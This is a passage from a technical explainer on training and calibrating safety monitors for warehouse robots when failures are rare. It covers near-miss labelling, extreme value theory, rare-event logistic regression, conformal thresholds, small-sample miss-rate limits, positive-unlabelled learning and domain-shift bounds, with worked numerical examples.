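A near miss is evidence of both danger and a successful recovery. Suppose a monitor has one input, the robot's speed when it is two metres from a shelf. In the log, robots travelled at up to 1.0 metres per second in uneventful runs and at 2.0 or more in runs that ended in a collision. Three other robots approached at 1.3, 1.5 and 1.7 metres per second, braked hard and stopped before hitting the shelf. A simple classifier might set the boundary halfway between the fastest safe example and the slowest unsafe one. That boundary is 1.85 metres per second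 if engineers label the near misses safe and 1.15 if they label them unsafe, so a robot approaching at 1.5 triggers an alarm only if the near misses are labelled unsafe.

The better label depends on why the robots stopped in time. If their brakes reliably stop them from 1.7 metres per second, an alarm at 1.3 is unnecessary. If a worker happened to pull the shelf out of the way, the "safe" label trains the monitor to classify an approach as safe when only luck prevented a collision. Engineers could also label the approach unsafe and the moments after the stop safe, but they would need to know when the danger began and ended.

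The people who label these runs may also misjudge them. Dillon and Tinsley (*How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, 2008) asked students and NASA staff and contractors to rate a project manager whose decisions led to success, a near miss or failure. Participants rated the manager about as highly after a near miss as after a success, but differently after a failure. In further experiments, people who had information about near misses chose riskier options than people without it. They felt safer without necessarily thinking failure was less likely.

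The effect can reverse if people see the event differently. In *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012) studied decisions about hurricane evacuation, Caribbean cruises and deep-water oil drilling. People who saw a near miss as a disaster that did not occur took more risks afterwards, while seeing it as a disaster that almost happened encouraged precautions. Dillon explains in *Close encounters* that the same event can look like proof of a system's resilience or of its vulnerability. For example, a hurricane that weakens just before it reaches a city could suggest either.

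*Airline Safety Improvement Through Experience with Near‐Misses* (Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley, 2016) analysed US airline data from 1990 to 2007. Airlines improved after accidents, including those of other airlines, and after near misses in which the danger was obvious. They did not improve after near misses without clear warnings of significant danger.

None of these studies tested people who label data for monitors, but if labellers make the same mistake, they will mark frightening near misses as unsafe and quiet ones as safe. The monitor would then learn how alarming an event looked, which may differ from how likely it was to end in a violation. Better reporting of near misses would not fix this, because the error occurs when people label events that are already in the log.

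### From near misses to crashes

Road-safety researchers can record how close each event came to a crash instead of labeling it "safe" or "unsafe". They then use extreme value theory, the statistics of unusually large or small observations, to estimate how often events end in a crash. Hydrologists use the same theory to estimate the height of floods larger than any on record.

Songchitruksa and Tarko (2006), in *The extreme value theory approach to safety estimation*, applied extreme value theory to right-angle collisions at junctions with traffic lights. They measured the time between one vehicle leaving the point where two paths cross and another arriving there. A shorter time means a closer call, and zero or less means a crash. They reversed the sign so that larger values meant more danger and any value of zero or above meant a crash.

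The theory says that, under fairly general conditions, the amounts by which observations exceed a high threshold approximately follow a generalized Pareto distribution. In Songchitruksa and Tarko, in *Using Imaging Technology to Evaluate Highway Safety*, the formula amounts to this:

chance that an excess is greater than *y* = (1 + *ξy*/*σ*)^(−1/*ξ*)

The scale *σ* sets how slowly the tail falls away, and the shape *ξ* sets whether it has an end. If *ξ* is negative, there is a largest possible excess. If *ξ* is positive, extreme events are more common than in an exponential tail. As *ξ* approaches zero, the formula becomes exponential:

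chance that an excess is greater than *y* = exp(−*y*/*σ*)

Suppose a fleet of cars has 500 conflicts in a year in which the time to collision falls below one second. A conflict that reaches 0.3 seconds exceeds the threshold by 0.7 seconds, and a crash exceeds it by the full second. If the tail is exponential with a scale of 0.25 seconds, the expected number of crashes is:

500 × exp(−1/0.25) = 500 × 0.0183 ≈ 9

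Each time the cutoff drops by a quarter of a second, about 37% of the events remain. Of the 500 conflicts, about 184 fall below 0.75 seconds, 68 below 0.5, 25 below 0.25, and 9 reach zero. Engineers can check the early part of this curve against many recorded conflicts, but they have few or no events for checking the end.

Small changes in the fitted curve greatly change the estimated number of crashes. A scale of 0.20 seconds would give about 3 crashes, and 0.30 seconds would give about 18. If the scale stayed at 0.25 seconds but the shape were 0.25 instead of zero, the estimate would be 31. With a shape of −0.25, the tail would end exactly at the point of collision, so the estimate would be zero.

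The estimate can also reveal a problem with the log. If crashes were independent and averaged nine a year, a year without any would happen about once in 10,000 years. If the log showed the 500 conflicts but no crashes, then probably either the curve was wrong or crashes had gone unrecorded.

The main assumption, according to *Road safety of passing maneuvers* (2018), is that the process behaves smoothly enough to extrapolate beyond the observed range. Songchitruksa and Tarko acknowledge that this is often impossible to check in practice. If the threshold is too low, ordinary traffic distorts the tail, and if it is too high, too few events remain to fit the curve. Close calls also tend to cluster, so the researchers divided their recordings into 15-minute blocks and modelled the most extreme values in each, rather than counting every event beyond a threshold.

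The estimates for seven of the twelve junctions fell within the confidence intervals from historical crash records. This is moderate support, especially as the estimates were very uncertain after only eight hours of observation. In a simulation, three to six weeks of observation gave about the same precision as four years of crash counts, which would save a lot of time and avoid having to wait for crashes to happen.

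More recent studies use time to collision in the same way. *Improving Crash Frequency Prediction from Simulated Traffic Conflicts* (2026) fits a generalized Pareto tail to conflicts in simulated traffic and counts a time to collision of zero or less as a crash. *Learning from geometry-aware near misses to real-time COR* (Anis, Zhou and Lord, 2025) uses much more detailed data on real traffic, from automated vehicles at 28 sites on Biscayne Boulevard in Miami. It models each vehicle as a rectangle and projects its path forward, including turns and acceleration, until it touches another vehicle or the edge of the road. Many earlier studies treated vehicles as circles or assumed that they moved in a straight line at constant speed.

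The study modelled conflicts between vehicles separately from conflicts with the road edge (kerbs and medians). Between junctions, relative speed, distance and deceleration were the main predictors of conflicts between vehicles, while distance was the main predictor of road-edge conflicts. At junctions, none of the measures of vehicle motion significantly predicted road-edge conflicts. AUROC ranged from 0.75 for road-edge conflicts at junctions to 0.89 for vehicle conflicts between junctions. A model of one kind of conflict would therefore predict the other poorly, even on the same road.

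These methods estimate how often crashes will happen, not when a monitor should raise an alarm. In its review of this research, *From Roadside Sensing to Risk-Informed Safety Control* (2026) similarly describes the output as a statistical estimate rather than an objective or constraint for controlling a vehicle. A warehouse could still use the estimates to decide which kinds of near miss deserve an early warning. If robots often came within half a second of hitting a shelf but the fitted tail implied almost no collisions, engineers would have some reason to label those approaches safe.

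Extreme value theory extrapolates to more severe events within one failure type. Five hundred close approaches to shelving could help estimate how often robots will hit shelves, but they provide no information about battery fires. Estimating how often robots will tip over on ramps would require a different measure, such as tilt, and a separate set of near misses. Even for collisions, the estimate covers only those that develop in the same way as the recorded near misses. A robot whose sensors cannot detect a glass door will hit it without braking, and a log of robots that braked late for shelves cannot show how often that will happen.

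## Few violations among many safe runs

Excluding the 300 runs that workers stopped, the warehouse log has 99,700 runs, of which 99,600 ended safely. A monitor that never raises an alarm would classify 99.9% of those 99,700 runs correctly, but its true positive rate would be zero and its balanced accuracy would be 0.5, no better than guessing.

Ordinary training can produce something close to this. A classifier usually learns by reducing its average error over all examples, and each violation here counts for only about a hundred-thousandth of that average. If each update to a neural network uses 64 random runs, about 94% of the updates will include no violation.

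Sometimes a monitor misses dangerous runs only because its warning threshold is too high. If one in ten trips up the ramp with a tall load ended in a violation, a good model would give such a trip a violation probability of 0.1. Software that warns only above 0.5, a common default, would never warn about these trips, although they are a hundred times as dangerous as the average run. Lowering the threshold fixes this without retraining.

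### Weighting and resampling

Class weighting makes errors on violations count for more during training. With a weight of 996 each, the 100 violations in the warehouse log count as much as the 99,600 safe runs. Resampling has a similar effect but changes the data, by repeating violations or discarding safe runs.

Discarding most of the safe runs loses relatively little information. *Logistic Regression in Rare Events Data* (King and Zeng, 2001) illustrates this with wars between countries. Its dataset has 303,814 records, each covering one pair of countries in one year, and only 0.34% of them record a war. The paper shows that researchers can keep every war and a small random sample of the peaceful pairs, losing little precision and saving up to 99% of the variable costs of collecting data. In logistic regression, the information from a record is proportional to *π*(1 − *π*), where *π* is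 the probability of the event. A record with a probability of 0.2 therefore provides about 160 times as much information as one with a probability of 0.001.

King and Zeng suggest that researchers who pay for each record will seldom want more than two to five times as many non-events as events. The warehouse has already recorded its safe runs, so discarding them saves only computing time. Engineers should still keep many safe runs for testing so that they can measure a low false positive rate.

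The violations and the safe runs also have to come from the same population. King and Zeng warn against comparing liver-cancer patients at a local hospital with a random sample of Americans who don't have the disease, because the two groups also differ in how readily they seek medical care. If a company took violations from all its warehouses but safe runs from a single quiet one, the monitor might learn only to recognise that building.

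### Correcting the probabilities

After resampling, a model's scores are too high to use as probabilities. Suppose engineers fit a logistic regression to all 100 violations and 400 safe runs, so that violations make up 20% of the training set but 0.1% of the log. Logistic regression calculates the logarithm of the odds of a violation by adding a constant, the intercept, to a weighted sum of the inputs. King and Zeng give a correction that changes only the intercept:

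corrected intercept = fitted intercept − ln[((1 − *τ*)/*τ*) × (*ȳ*/(1 − *ȳ*))]

Here *τ* is the share of violations among all runs and *ȳ* is their share of the training set. In the example, (1 − *τ*)/*τ* is 996 and *ȳ*/(1 − *ȳ*) is 0.25, so the correction subtracts ln 249, or about 5.5, which divides the odds by 249. A score of 0.9, or odds of 9 to 1, becomes odds of 9 to 249, a probability of about 3.5%.

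Engineers can instead restore the original proportions during training by giving each violation a weight of *τ*/*ȳ* and each safe run a weight of (1 − *τ*)/(1 − *ȳ*). In the example, these weights are about 0.005 and 1.25. King and Zeng usually prefer this weighting to the intercept correction when *τ* is known, because it is less sensitive to errors in the form of the model. Class weights have the opposite effect, making violations count for more. If engineers have used a class weight of 996 for violations in a logistic regression, they can correct its probabilities by dividing the odds by 996.

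The intercept correction lowers every run's log odds by the same amount, so the runs stay in the same order and AUROC doesn't change. The correction matters when someone uses the probability to make a decision. If a needless stop costs $5 and a violation costs $1,000, stopping a robot is worthwhile when the probability of a violation is above 0.5%. A run with an uncorrected probability of 50% has a corrected probability of 0.4%, so the robot should continue. The corrected probability is accurate only if *τ* is, and it will be too low if many violations never reached the log.

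Logistic regression also tends to underestimate rare events when nobody has resampled the data. With thousands of safe runs, a model has examples of almost the full range of safe speeds. With five collisions, the slowest one in the log is probably faster than the slowest that could happen, so the model sets the boundary too high. For a simplified model with one input, King and Zeng estimate the resulting error in the intercept as roughly:

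(*π̄* − 0.5) / (*nπ̄*(1 − *π̄*))

In this formula, *n* is the number of runs and *π̄* is the average probability of a violation. When violations are rare, the result is close to −0.5 divided by the number of violations. The estimated odds would be about 0.5% too low with 100 violations and about 10% too low with the five cases of tipping over on a ramp. Adding a million safe runs would hardly change either figure.

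King and Zeng also give a correction for this bias, but none of these methods adds information about unsafe states. Eight of the failure types in the log occurred only once each. Repeating one of those violations 996 times gives 996 records of the same robot in the same aisle with the same load.

### Why most alarms are false

Suppose a monitor catches 90% of violations and raises false alarms on 1% of safe runs. On the warehouse log it would raise 90 true alarms and 996 false ones, so only about 8% of its alarms would be real. In general:

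share of alarms that are real = *b* × TPR / (*b* × TPR + (1 − *b*) × FPR)

Here *b* is the base rate, and TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates. A monitor that caught every violation would raise the share only to 9%. Reducing false alarms has a much larger effect:

| False positive rate | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90 | 996 | 8% |
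| 0.1% | 90 | about 100 | 47% |
| 0.01% | 90 | about 10 | 90% |

Axelsson applied this argument to software that detects attacks on computer networks in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (1999). In a longer version, *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), Axelsson credits the approach to earlier papers by Matthews. The example is a small network that produces a million log records a day and suffers two intrusions, each affecting ten records. A detector that caught every intrusion would still need a false positive rate of 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. At a rate of 1 in 1,000, about 2% of its alarms would be real.

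False alarms are a problem partly because they lead people to stop responding to alarms. Axelsson knew of no experiments on this in intrusion detection, but research on power stations, paper mills and large ships suggested that most operators would stop trusting an alarm that was wrong half the time. In the warehouse, 11 out of 12 alarms would be wrong.

Whether so many false alarms are acceptable depends on what an alarm does. If it calls a worker across the building, the worker will soon ignore it. If it makes the robot drive slowly for ten seconds, a chance to prevent 90 violations may be worth 996 unnecessary slowdowns in almost 100,000 runs. A run with an alarm is still about 80 times as likely as the average run to end in a violation.

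### Thresholds from successful runs

Robot researchers often set alarm thresholds by conformal prediction, a statistical method that can limit false alarms to a chosen rate *α* using only successful runs. A simple version has five steps:

1. Train the monitor, then set aside *n* successful runs that were not part of its training. These are the calibration runs.
2. Find the highest failure score in each calibration run.
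3. Sort these scores from lowest to highest.
4. Take the score at position (*n* + 1)(1 − *α*), rounded up, as the threshold.
5. Raise an alarm in a new run as soon as its score exceeds the threshold.

With 99 calibration runs and a limit of 5%, the threshold is the 95th-lowest score. If a new successful run is like the calibration runs, its highest score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so it has a 5% chance of landing in the top five and causing a false alarm. This holds for any distribution of scores. Because the method uses the highest score in each run, the limit applies to the whole run, and Agia states the guarantee in this form. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) uses a version of this method that first smooths the scores, so that a momentary spike does not count as the highest.

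The "+ 1" in step 4 matters when there are few calibration runs. *Robot-WATCHDOG* (2026), which omits this correction, describes its false-alarm rate as approximate. With 20 calibration runs, the uncorrected rule could choose the 19th score, which would make the chance of a false alarm 2 in 21, or 9.5%, instead of 5%.

Even the corrected limit holds only on average over the calibration sets that engineers might have drawn. With 19 runs and a limit of 5%, the threshold is the highest of the 19 scores. If those runs all happened to have low scores, the threshold would be too low. There is about a 14% chance (0.9¹⁹) that the monitor's real false-alarm rate is above 10%.

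Stricter limits also require more runs, at least 19 for 5% and 999 for 0.1%. The warehouse has enough for both, but a laboratory with a few dozen runs does not have enough for 0.1%. *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (Xu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) uses 5% in its robot experiments. In the warehouse, a false positive rate of 5% would mean 4,980 false alarms, so at most 2% of alarms would be real.

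A single threshold can work poorly if scores normally rise during difficult parts of a task. Xu and colleagues therefore let the threshold change over time. They use one group of successful runs to calculate the average score at each step. For each run in a second group, they find the largest deviation from that average, scaled by how much scores normally vary. A high quantile of these deviations determines how far above the average to set the threshold. If scores averaged 0.2 while a robot drove and 0.5 while it lifted a box, and the margin were 0.15, the thresholds would be 0.35 and 0.65. A score of 0.5 would trigger an alarm during driving but not during lifting.

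A threshold that varies by time step works only if new runs keep roughly the same timing as the calibration runs. *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) uses a constant threshold because a robot in changed conditions may work faster or slower, so its score at step 50 might come from a different part of the task than in the calibration runs.

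With either kind of threshold, the guarantee limits false alarms but not missed failures. Even a monitor that produced random numbers would satisfy it. With a 5% limit, that monitor would raise alarms in about 5% of successful runs and about 5% of failed ones, so it would miss about 95% of failures.

The guarantee also requires the calibration runs and the new run to be exchangeable, meaning that every order of the runs is equally likely. A new building, a worn wheel or a drifting sensor can break this condition, and the limit may then fail badly. When Xu and colleagues changed the objects in front of their real robots but kept the old thresholds, some detectors flagged most runs, including successful ones. Recalibrating on successful runs from the new conditions gave better results. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* keeps thresholds from familiar tasks because successful runs had similar scores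 on familiar and unfamiliar tasks. This similarity supports reusing the thresholds on the tasks tested, but doesn't guarantee that they will work on others.

### Thresholds from violations

Engineers can limit missed violations by calibrating on violations instead. Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2021), in *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction*, do this for a driver-warning system and a robot that grasps objects. In the warehouse, engineers could set aside *n* violations, find the highest score the monitor gave each run before the violation, and set the threshold just below the lowest of those scores. The score for a new violation of the same kind would be equally likely to have any rank among the *n* + 1 scores. The monitor would miss the violation only if its score were the lowest, which has a probability of at most 1/(*n* + 1), so 19 violations are enough for a limit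 of 5%.

This may cause many false alarms. One violation that looked ordinary until the last moment can lower the threshold so much that most safe runs trigger an alarm. Luo and colleagues kept false positives below 1% in many of their tests, but this rate depends on how well the score separates safe runs from unsafe ones.

The limit also applies to all the violations in the log taken together, so a monitor could meet it and still miss most of the rare types. Engineers could calibrate each type separately, but the lowest limit that the 12 collisions with people could support is 1 in 13, or about 8%. For a type with one example, the lowest limit would be 50%, and a type that never occurred would have no limit.

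Luo and colleagues point out that their guarantee applies to each dangerous situation separately, so misses can be correlated. This matters little to a driver who will probably have at most one serious collision. A company with a large fleet might have several misses at once, although the researchers found little correlation in two real driving datasets.

### What a handful of failures can show

Testing a finished monitor takes more violations than setting its threshold. Luo and colleagues note that catching 30 out of 30 dangerous situations does not prove that a monitor's miss rate is below 5%. If the miss rate is *p* and the tests are independent, the chance of no misses in *n* tests is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The largest miss rate that remains plausible at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

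(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*, which is called the rule of three. After 30 tests without a miss, the miss rate could still be about 10%. It takes 59 tests without a miss to show that the rate is below 5%, and 299 to show that it is below 1%.

The table gives the exact limits for a monitor that caught every violation in the warehouse log, assuming that engineers had used none of them for training:

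| Failure type | Violations, all caught | Miss rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|---|
| Collision with shelving | 50 | 6% |
| Dropped load | 25 | 11% |
| Collision with a person | 12 | 22% |
| Tipping over on a ramp | 5 | 45% |
| Any type that occurred once | 1 | 95% |

A monitor could therefore catch every collision with a person in the test data and still have a true miss rate of one in five. In practice, engineers need many of the violations for training, so fewer would be left for testing and the upper limits on miss rates would be even higher.

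Real robot studies often have about this much data. In *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*, Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026) built a monitor that breaks a robot model's internal activations into simpler features, such as one that is active when the gripper is about to close. They tested it on a robot arm with two tasks. In one, the arm had to put a pot on a stove and a lid on the pot, and 11 of 19 attempts failed. In the other, it had to stack two cups inside a third, and 14 of 22 failed. With so few attempts, they trained the monitor on all but one, tested it on the one left out, and repeated this for every attempt.

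The best monitor for the stove task had an AUROC of 0.84, with a 95% interval from 0.64 to 1.00. This AUROC is based on 11 failures and 8 successes, which form 88 pairs. Each success appears in 11 pairs, so changing the score of one success could move the AUROC by up to 0.125. The researchers had chosen the candidate monitors in advance, but 0.84 is somewhat optimistic because it is the best result among them. Their main monitor had an AUROC of 0.70 on the stove task and 0.60 on the cups task, and both intervals included 0.5, the AUROC for guessing.

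At its chosen threshold, the best stove monitor caught 8 of the 11 failures (exact 95% interval 39% to 94%) and raised a false alarm in 1 of the 8 successes (0.3% to 53%). Eight of its nine alarms were real, partly because more than half of the attempts failed. With the same detection and false-alarm rates in the warehouse, where violations are much rarer, about 0.6% of alarms would be real.

Ahmed and colleagues also tested whether the small number of attempts explained the weak results. They had many more recordings of OpenVLA, another robot model, in simulation. They drew random subsets with the same numbers of failures and successes as the real tasks, and retrained the monitor on each. The median AUROC was still between 0.86 and 1.00. They then retrained the real robot's monitors on 6, 10 or 14 attempts, and the AUROC did not rise with the number of attempts.

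They concluded that the recordings contained too little of each failure. Simulated failures ran until the time limit, so 64% to 66% of their frames came after the failure began. On the real robot, an operator stopped each failing attempt about two seconds after it went wrong, so only 9% to 14% of the frames came after the failure began. If they are right, a company could improve its log by letting harmless failures run longer, such as when a robot arm keeps reaching for a cup it has missed.

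The test supports this explanation but doesn't settle it. The real and simulated robots ran different models on different tasks, and the simulated monitor still used features extracted from the full dataset. Results on the real robot also varied by about 0.1 between random draws, which could hide a modest benefit of using 14 attempts instead of 6. Cutting the simulated failures off after two seconds would be a more direct test.

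The failures varied little, and more footage of each one would not change that. All 11 stove failures involved the lid, and all 14 cup failures came from one arrangement of the objects. In the cup task, the best monitor detected the six failures involving the second cup but missed the four involving the first, because those four ended before the robot reached any state the monitor had learned to recognise.

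## Failures of a kind the log does not contain

The warehouse log has 12 failure types, but the next violation may be of a new type. What a monitor can learn about that type depends partly on the log's runs without violations, which it needs for comparison. Suppose engineers kept only the 100 violations. A monitor that always raised an alarm would be right about all 100, so training on them could not improve it, even though it would be useless in the warehouse.

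### When unlabelled runs may hide violations

Some runs with no recorded violation may have ended in violations that nobody noticed. Researchers call learning from such a log positive and unlabelled learning. The recorded violations are the positive examples, and all other runs are unlabelled.

Elkan and Noto (2008), in *Learning Classifiers from Only Positive and Unlabeled Data*, showed that an ordinary classifier can cope with this if every violation has the same chance *c* of reaching the log as a violation. Engineers first train a classifier to separate recorded violations from all other runs. Its score *g* estimates the probability that a run is a recorded violation. This requires both that the run is a violation and that someone recorded it, so *g* equals the probability of a violation multiplied by *c*. Dividing by *c* gives:

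probability of a violation = *g* / *c*

If the log records half of all violations, a run with a score of 0.1 has a 0.2 chance of being a violation. Every score changes by the same factor, so engineers who only want to rank runs by danger can skip the correction.

Engineers can also use the result to retrain the monitor. Each unlabelled run then counts partly as a violation, with this weight, and partly as a safe run:

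weight as a violation = ((1 − *c*) / *c*) × (*g* / (1 − *g*))

With *c* at 0.5 and a score of 0.1, the run counts as 0.11 of a violation and 0.89 of a safe run.

Elkan and Noto estimate *c* as the classifier's average score on recorded violations held out of its training. In a simulated example where the true value was 0.2, 20 such cases gave an estimate of 0.193. But the estimate is correct only if the features of each recorded violation show with certainty that it was a violation. They may do so during a collision, but rarely in the moments before one. Suppose every violation came from taking a tall load up the ramp, which goes wrong one time in ten, and the log recorded half of those violations. The classifier would give each of these trips a score of 0.05, so engineers would estimate *c* as 0.05 instead of 0.5. The corrected probability of a violation would be 1, when the true probability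 is 0.1.

Selective reporting breaks the main assumption, that every violation is equally likely to reach the log. Bekker, Robberechts and Davis (2018), in *Beyond the Selected Completely At Random Assumption*, give the example of medical records, which contain a diagnosis only if the patient saw a doctor. Whether patients do so depends on how bad their symptoms are and on their social and economic position. Bekker et al. replace *c*, the constant chance of being recorded, with a propensity score that varies with the features of the case. A recorded violation with a propensity of *e* then stands for 1/*e* violations.

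In the earlier bumper-sensor example, the log labels 40 of the 50 fast collisions and 10 of the 50 slow ones as violations. Dividing both counts by a single *c* of 0.5 gives 80 fast collisions and 20 slow ones, which is still wrong. Dividing by the separate propensities of 0.8 and 0.2 gives 50 of each. In training, each slow collision labeled as a violation counts as five violations and as minus four safe runs. Over the ten such collisions, the negative weights cancel the 40 slow collisions that the log labels as safe runs.

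Engineers seldom know the propensities. If a propensity could take any value for any run, nobody could tell a rare danger from one that people rarely record. Bekker and colleagues therefore assume that recording depends on fewer features than danger does, such as speed alone. According to *Learning from biased positive-unlabeled data via threshold calibration*, existing methods must either estimate propensities or rely on overly restrictive assumptions.

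No propensity score helps if the chance of recording is zero, as it would be for battery fires that always destroy the recorder.

### Two warehouses with the same log

Suppose no battery in the log ever got hotter than 60°C. Imagine two warehouses that are identical except that hotter batteries catch fire in only one of them. Both produce the same log, so training on it produces the same monitor. When a battery reaches 65°C, that monitor either raises an alarm in both warehouses or in neither, so it is wrong in one of them.

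A better algorithm or a larger log of cool batteries would not change this. Raising the alarm at random would not help either, because a monitor that did so half the time would be wrong half the time in both warehouses.

Anyone who knows about batteries would think the second warehouse more likely than the first, and the argument is consistent with that. But that knowledge comes from chemistry and from other batteries, so engineers have to put it into the monitor through its inputs, its design or additional data.

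### A bound on error in new conditions

Learning theorists have worked out how far a classifier's error can rise when conditions change. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, compare a source domain, which here means the conditions in the log, with a target domain, the new conditions. They consider all the monitors that a training method could produce. With high probability, every one of them satisfies:

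target error ≤ source error + ½ × divergence + sampling term + *λ*

The source error is the share of cases the monitor gets wrong under the recorded conditions. Engineers can estimate it by testing the monitor on runs kept out of training.

The divergence measures how different the two sets of conditions are, counting only differences that could matter to these monitors. Any two monitors may disagree more often in one set of conditions than in the other. The divergence is twice the largest such difference in disagreement rate across all pairs of monitors, so it lies between 0 and 2. Estimating it requires samples from the new conditions but no labels. In practice, engineers can approximate it by training a classifier to tell old samples from new ones. A more accurate classifier indicates a larger divergence.

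The sampling term allows for having only a finite number of these samples:

sampling term = 4 × √((2*d* ln(2*m*) + ln(2/*δ*)) / *m*)

Here *m* is the number of samples from each domain, *δ* is the accepted chance that the bound fails, and *d* is the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible the monitors are. Linear monitors with nine inputs have a *d* of 10. With 100,000 samples from each domain and a *δ* of 5%, the term is about 0.20. With 1,000 samples it is about 1.6, which makes the bound useless because an error rate cannot exceed 1.

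The last term, *λ*, is the lowest total error that any single monitor could achieve across the two domains. Suppose hard braking is routine in the main warehouse but means a skid on the icy floor of a cold store. A monitor whose only input is braking force cannot be right in both places, so *λ* is large. Without labels from the new conditions, engineers have to assume that *λ* is small.

For the hot batteries, *λ* could be zero, because in either warehouse some monitor would be right about both cool and hot batteries. The bound is still weak because hot batteries are common in the new conditions and absent from the log, which makes the divergence large.

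A large bound does not prove that a monitor will fail, but *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben David, Lu and colleagues, 2010) proves limits on what any algorithm can guarantee when it has labelled data from the old conditions and only unlabelled data from the new ones. Even if any given state is equally dangerous in both, no such algorithm can guarantee success unless the conditions are similar and a single classifier works well in both. The paper also shows that a popular remedy, giving more weight to old examples that resemble the new conditions, is unreliable. For some pairs of problems with identical training data, it greatly improves the result in one and badly harms it in the other.

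Unlabelled data can still be valuable under stronger assumptions. *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David and Urner) describes settings in which an algorithm needs a very large number of samples, but most can be unlabelled samples from the new conditions. A company about to open a second warehouse could collect these by driving its robots around the building, but a team with only the old log would have no way to get them.

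The bound is also weak for a safety monitor because it counts every error equally. If violations were as rare in a new building as in the log, a monitor guaranteed to have an error below 1% there could still miss every violation.

### Assumptions that allow extrapolation

Since the log cannot show what happens in unvisited states, any monitor that is right about them relies on an assumption. The simplest is smoothness, the idea that similar states are about equally dangerous. If a robot can pass a shelf safely at 1.0 and at 1.2 metres per second, it can probably do so at 1.1. Bensalem and colleagues outline a monitor that applies this idea. It clusters recorded behaviour, draws a box around each cluster, and labels the box good or bad. New behaviour inside a box gets that box's label. Some proofs for control barrier functions depend on a stricter version, a limit on how fast danger can change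 between states. Smoothness fails at abrupt boundaries such as the edge of a loading dock, where moving two centimetres can take a robot from safe to falling.

A new failure type may also share a cause with a recorded one. A worn wheel could make a robot wobble and then hit shelving, drop its load or tip over. A monitor that learned to recognise the wobble from logs of collisions alone could warn of all three. *I-FailSense* succeeded in a similar way, because one check on the robot's movement exposed both kinds of failure.

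A monitor that uses known physics can extrapolate much further from the log. A robot that brakes at 2 metres per second squared needs *v*²/4 metres to stop from a speed of *v* metres per second, so at 3 metres per second it needs 2.25 metres. The monitor can therefore predict that a robot moving at that speed will hit a shelf 2 metres ahead, even if no robot in the log went faster than 2 metres per second. However, the prediction is only as accurate as the braking figure. On a wet floor that halved the braking force, the robot would need 4.5 metres to stop.

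Finally, engineers can rely on a shared representation, a way of describing states that makes old and new dangers look alike. Monitors that read the internal activations of large robot models are built in the hope that those models have learned such a representation, since they have trained on far more data than any failure log contains. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues suggest in *Analysis of Representations for Domain Adaptation* that a good representation is crucial to adapting a classifier. But similarity alone is not enough. A representation that ignored colour might reduce the divergence by making two buildings look the same, but it would also hide a red warning light, and *λ* would rise if the light mattered in only one building.

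### Relying on a model of the system

*Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring* (Skurka, Junges and colleagues, 2026) presents monitors that depend heavily on known dynamics. The system is described as a hidden Markov model, which moves between states with fixed probabilities, and the monitor receives only noisy observations of those states. In one example, an aircraft has to land while vehicles cross the runway, and its cameras sometimes give the wrong positions for those vehicles.

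Engineers supply the list of states and the possible moves between them, and the method learns the probabilities from recorded runs. Each probability is a range that starts out almost as wide as possible and narrows as evidence arrives. Suppose a robot's battery can go from "hot" to "on fire", and the initial range for that move is 0.01 to 0.99. If engineers give this starting range the weight of two observations, then after *N* visits to the "hot" state and *k* fires the upper limit is:

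upper limit = (2 × 0.99 + *k*) / (2 + *N*)

After eight visits to the hot-battery state without a fire, the upper limit on the chance of fire is about 20%, and after 998 it is about 0.2%. If no robot in the log ever had a hot battery, the limit stays at 99%. The monitor calculates the highest risk consistent with all the ranges, so it treats a hot battery as dangerous until there is evidence that it is safe. An ordinary hidden Markov model, which counts how often each move occurred, would put the risk of fire at zero after the same eight visits.

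This caution worked as intended in the experiments. In one simulation of two robots, the ordinary model underestimated the risk in almost half of the test cases, while the model with ranges almost always overestimated it. In a benchmark the researchers designed to include regions that the system rarely enters, the ordinary model sometimes rated very dangerous situations as low risk.

Skurka and colleagues compared their monitors with two that learned directly from observations, without a model of the system. One used regression, and the other combined a neural network with conformal prediction. Both were much less accurate, even with as much data as the largest sample the new method used. But the comparison favours the new method, because that method also had the correct list of states and moves, and because the conformal method was designed for systems without randomness.

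The monitors were usually less accurate when the researchers hid some of the state variables. In a simplified game of snakes and ladders with hidden variables, even the cautious monitor sometimes underestimated the risk. None of the methods learned a reasonable monitor for the two largest aircraft benchmarks, the smaller of which has 10,760 states. Skurka and colleagues suspect that violations were too rare there and that learning stopped too early.

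The method also collects new data during training. When its ranges are too wide, it runs the system again from states near the uncertain ones. In one benchmark, this produced an equally good monitor after exploring about two-thirds as many states. A simulator makes this easy, but a company with only old recordings would have to accept the wide ranges and the false alarms they cause.

The model also covers only dangers that its designers included. If they listed "hot" and "on fire" as battery states, the monitor can be cautious about fires even when the log contains none. It can't do this if they left out the battery, because there is then no range to widen.

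### Estimating the share of unrecorded types

The log gives some indication of how often unrecorded types of failure will occur, even if nobody knows what they are. Safety engineers have good reason to want such an estimate. *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (2024) cites a requirement that developers of automated vehicles show, with enough confidence, that the remaining risk from unknown hazardous scenarios is acceptable.

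A standard method comes from the mathematicians I. J. Good and Alan Turing. Lee and Böhme (2024), in *How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen*, explain it with an urn of coloured balls. After drawing *n* balls and putting each one back, what is the chance that the next has a new colour? The Good–Turing estimate is the number of colours drawn exactly once, divided by *n*. Eight of the 12 failure types occurred once among the warehouse's 100 violations, so the estimate is:

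8 / 100 = 8%

This works because a violation taken out of the log at random has an 8% chance of being the only one of its type, and so of being new to a monitor trained on the other 99.

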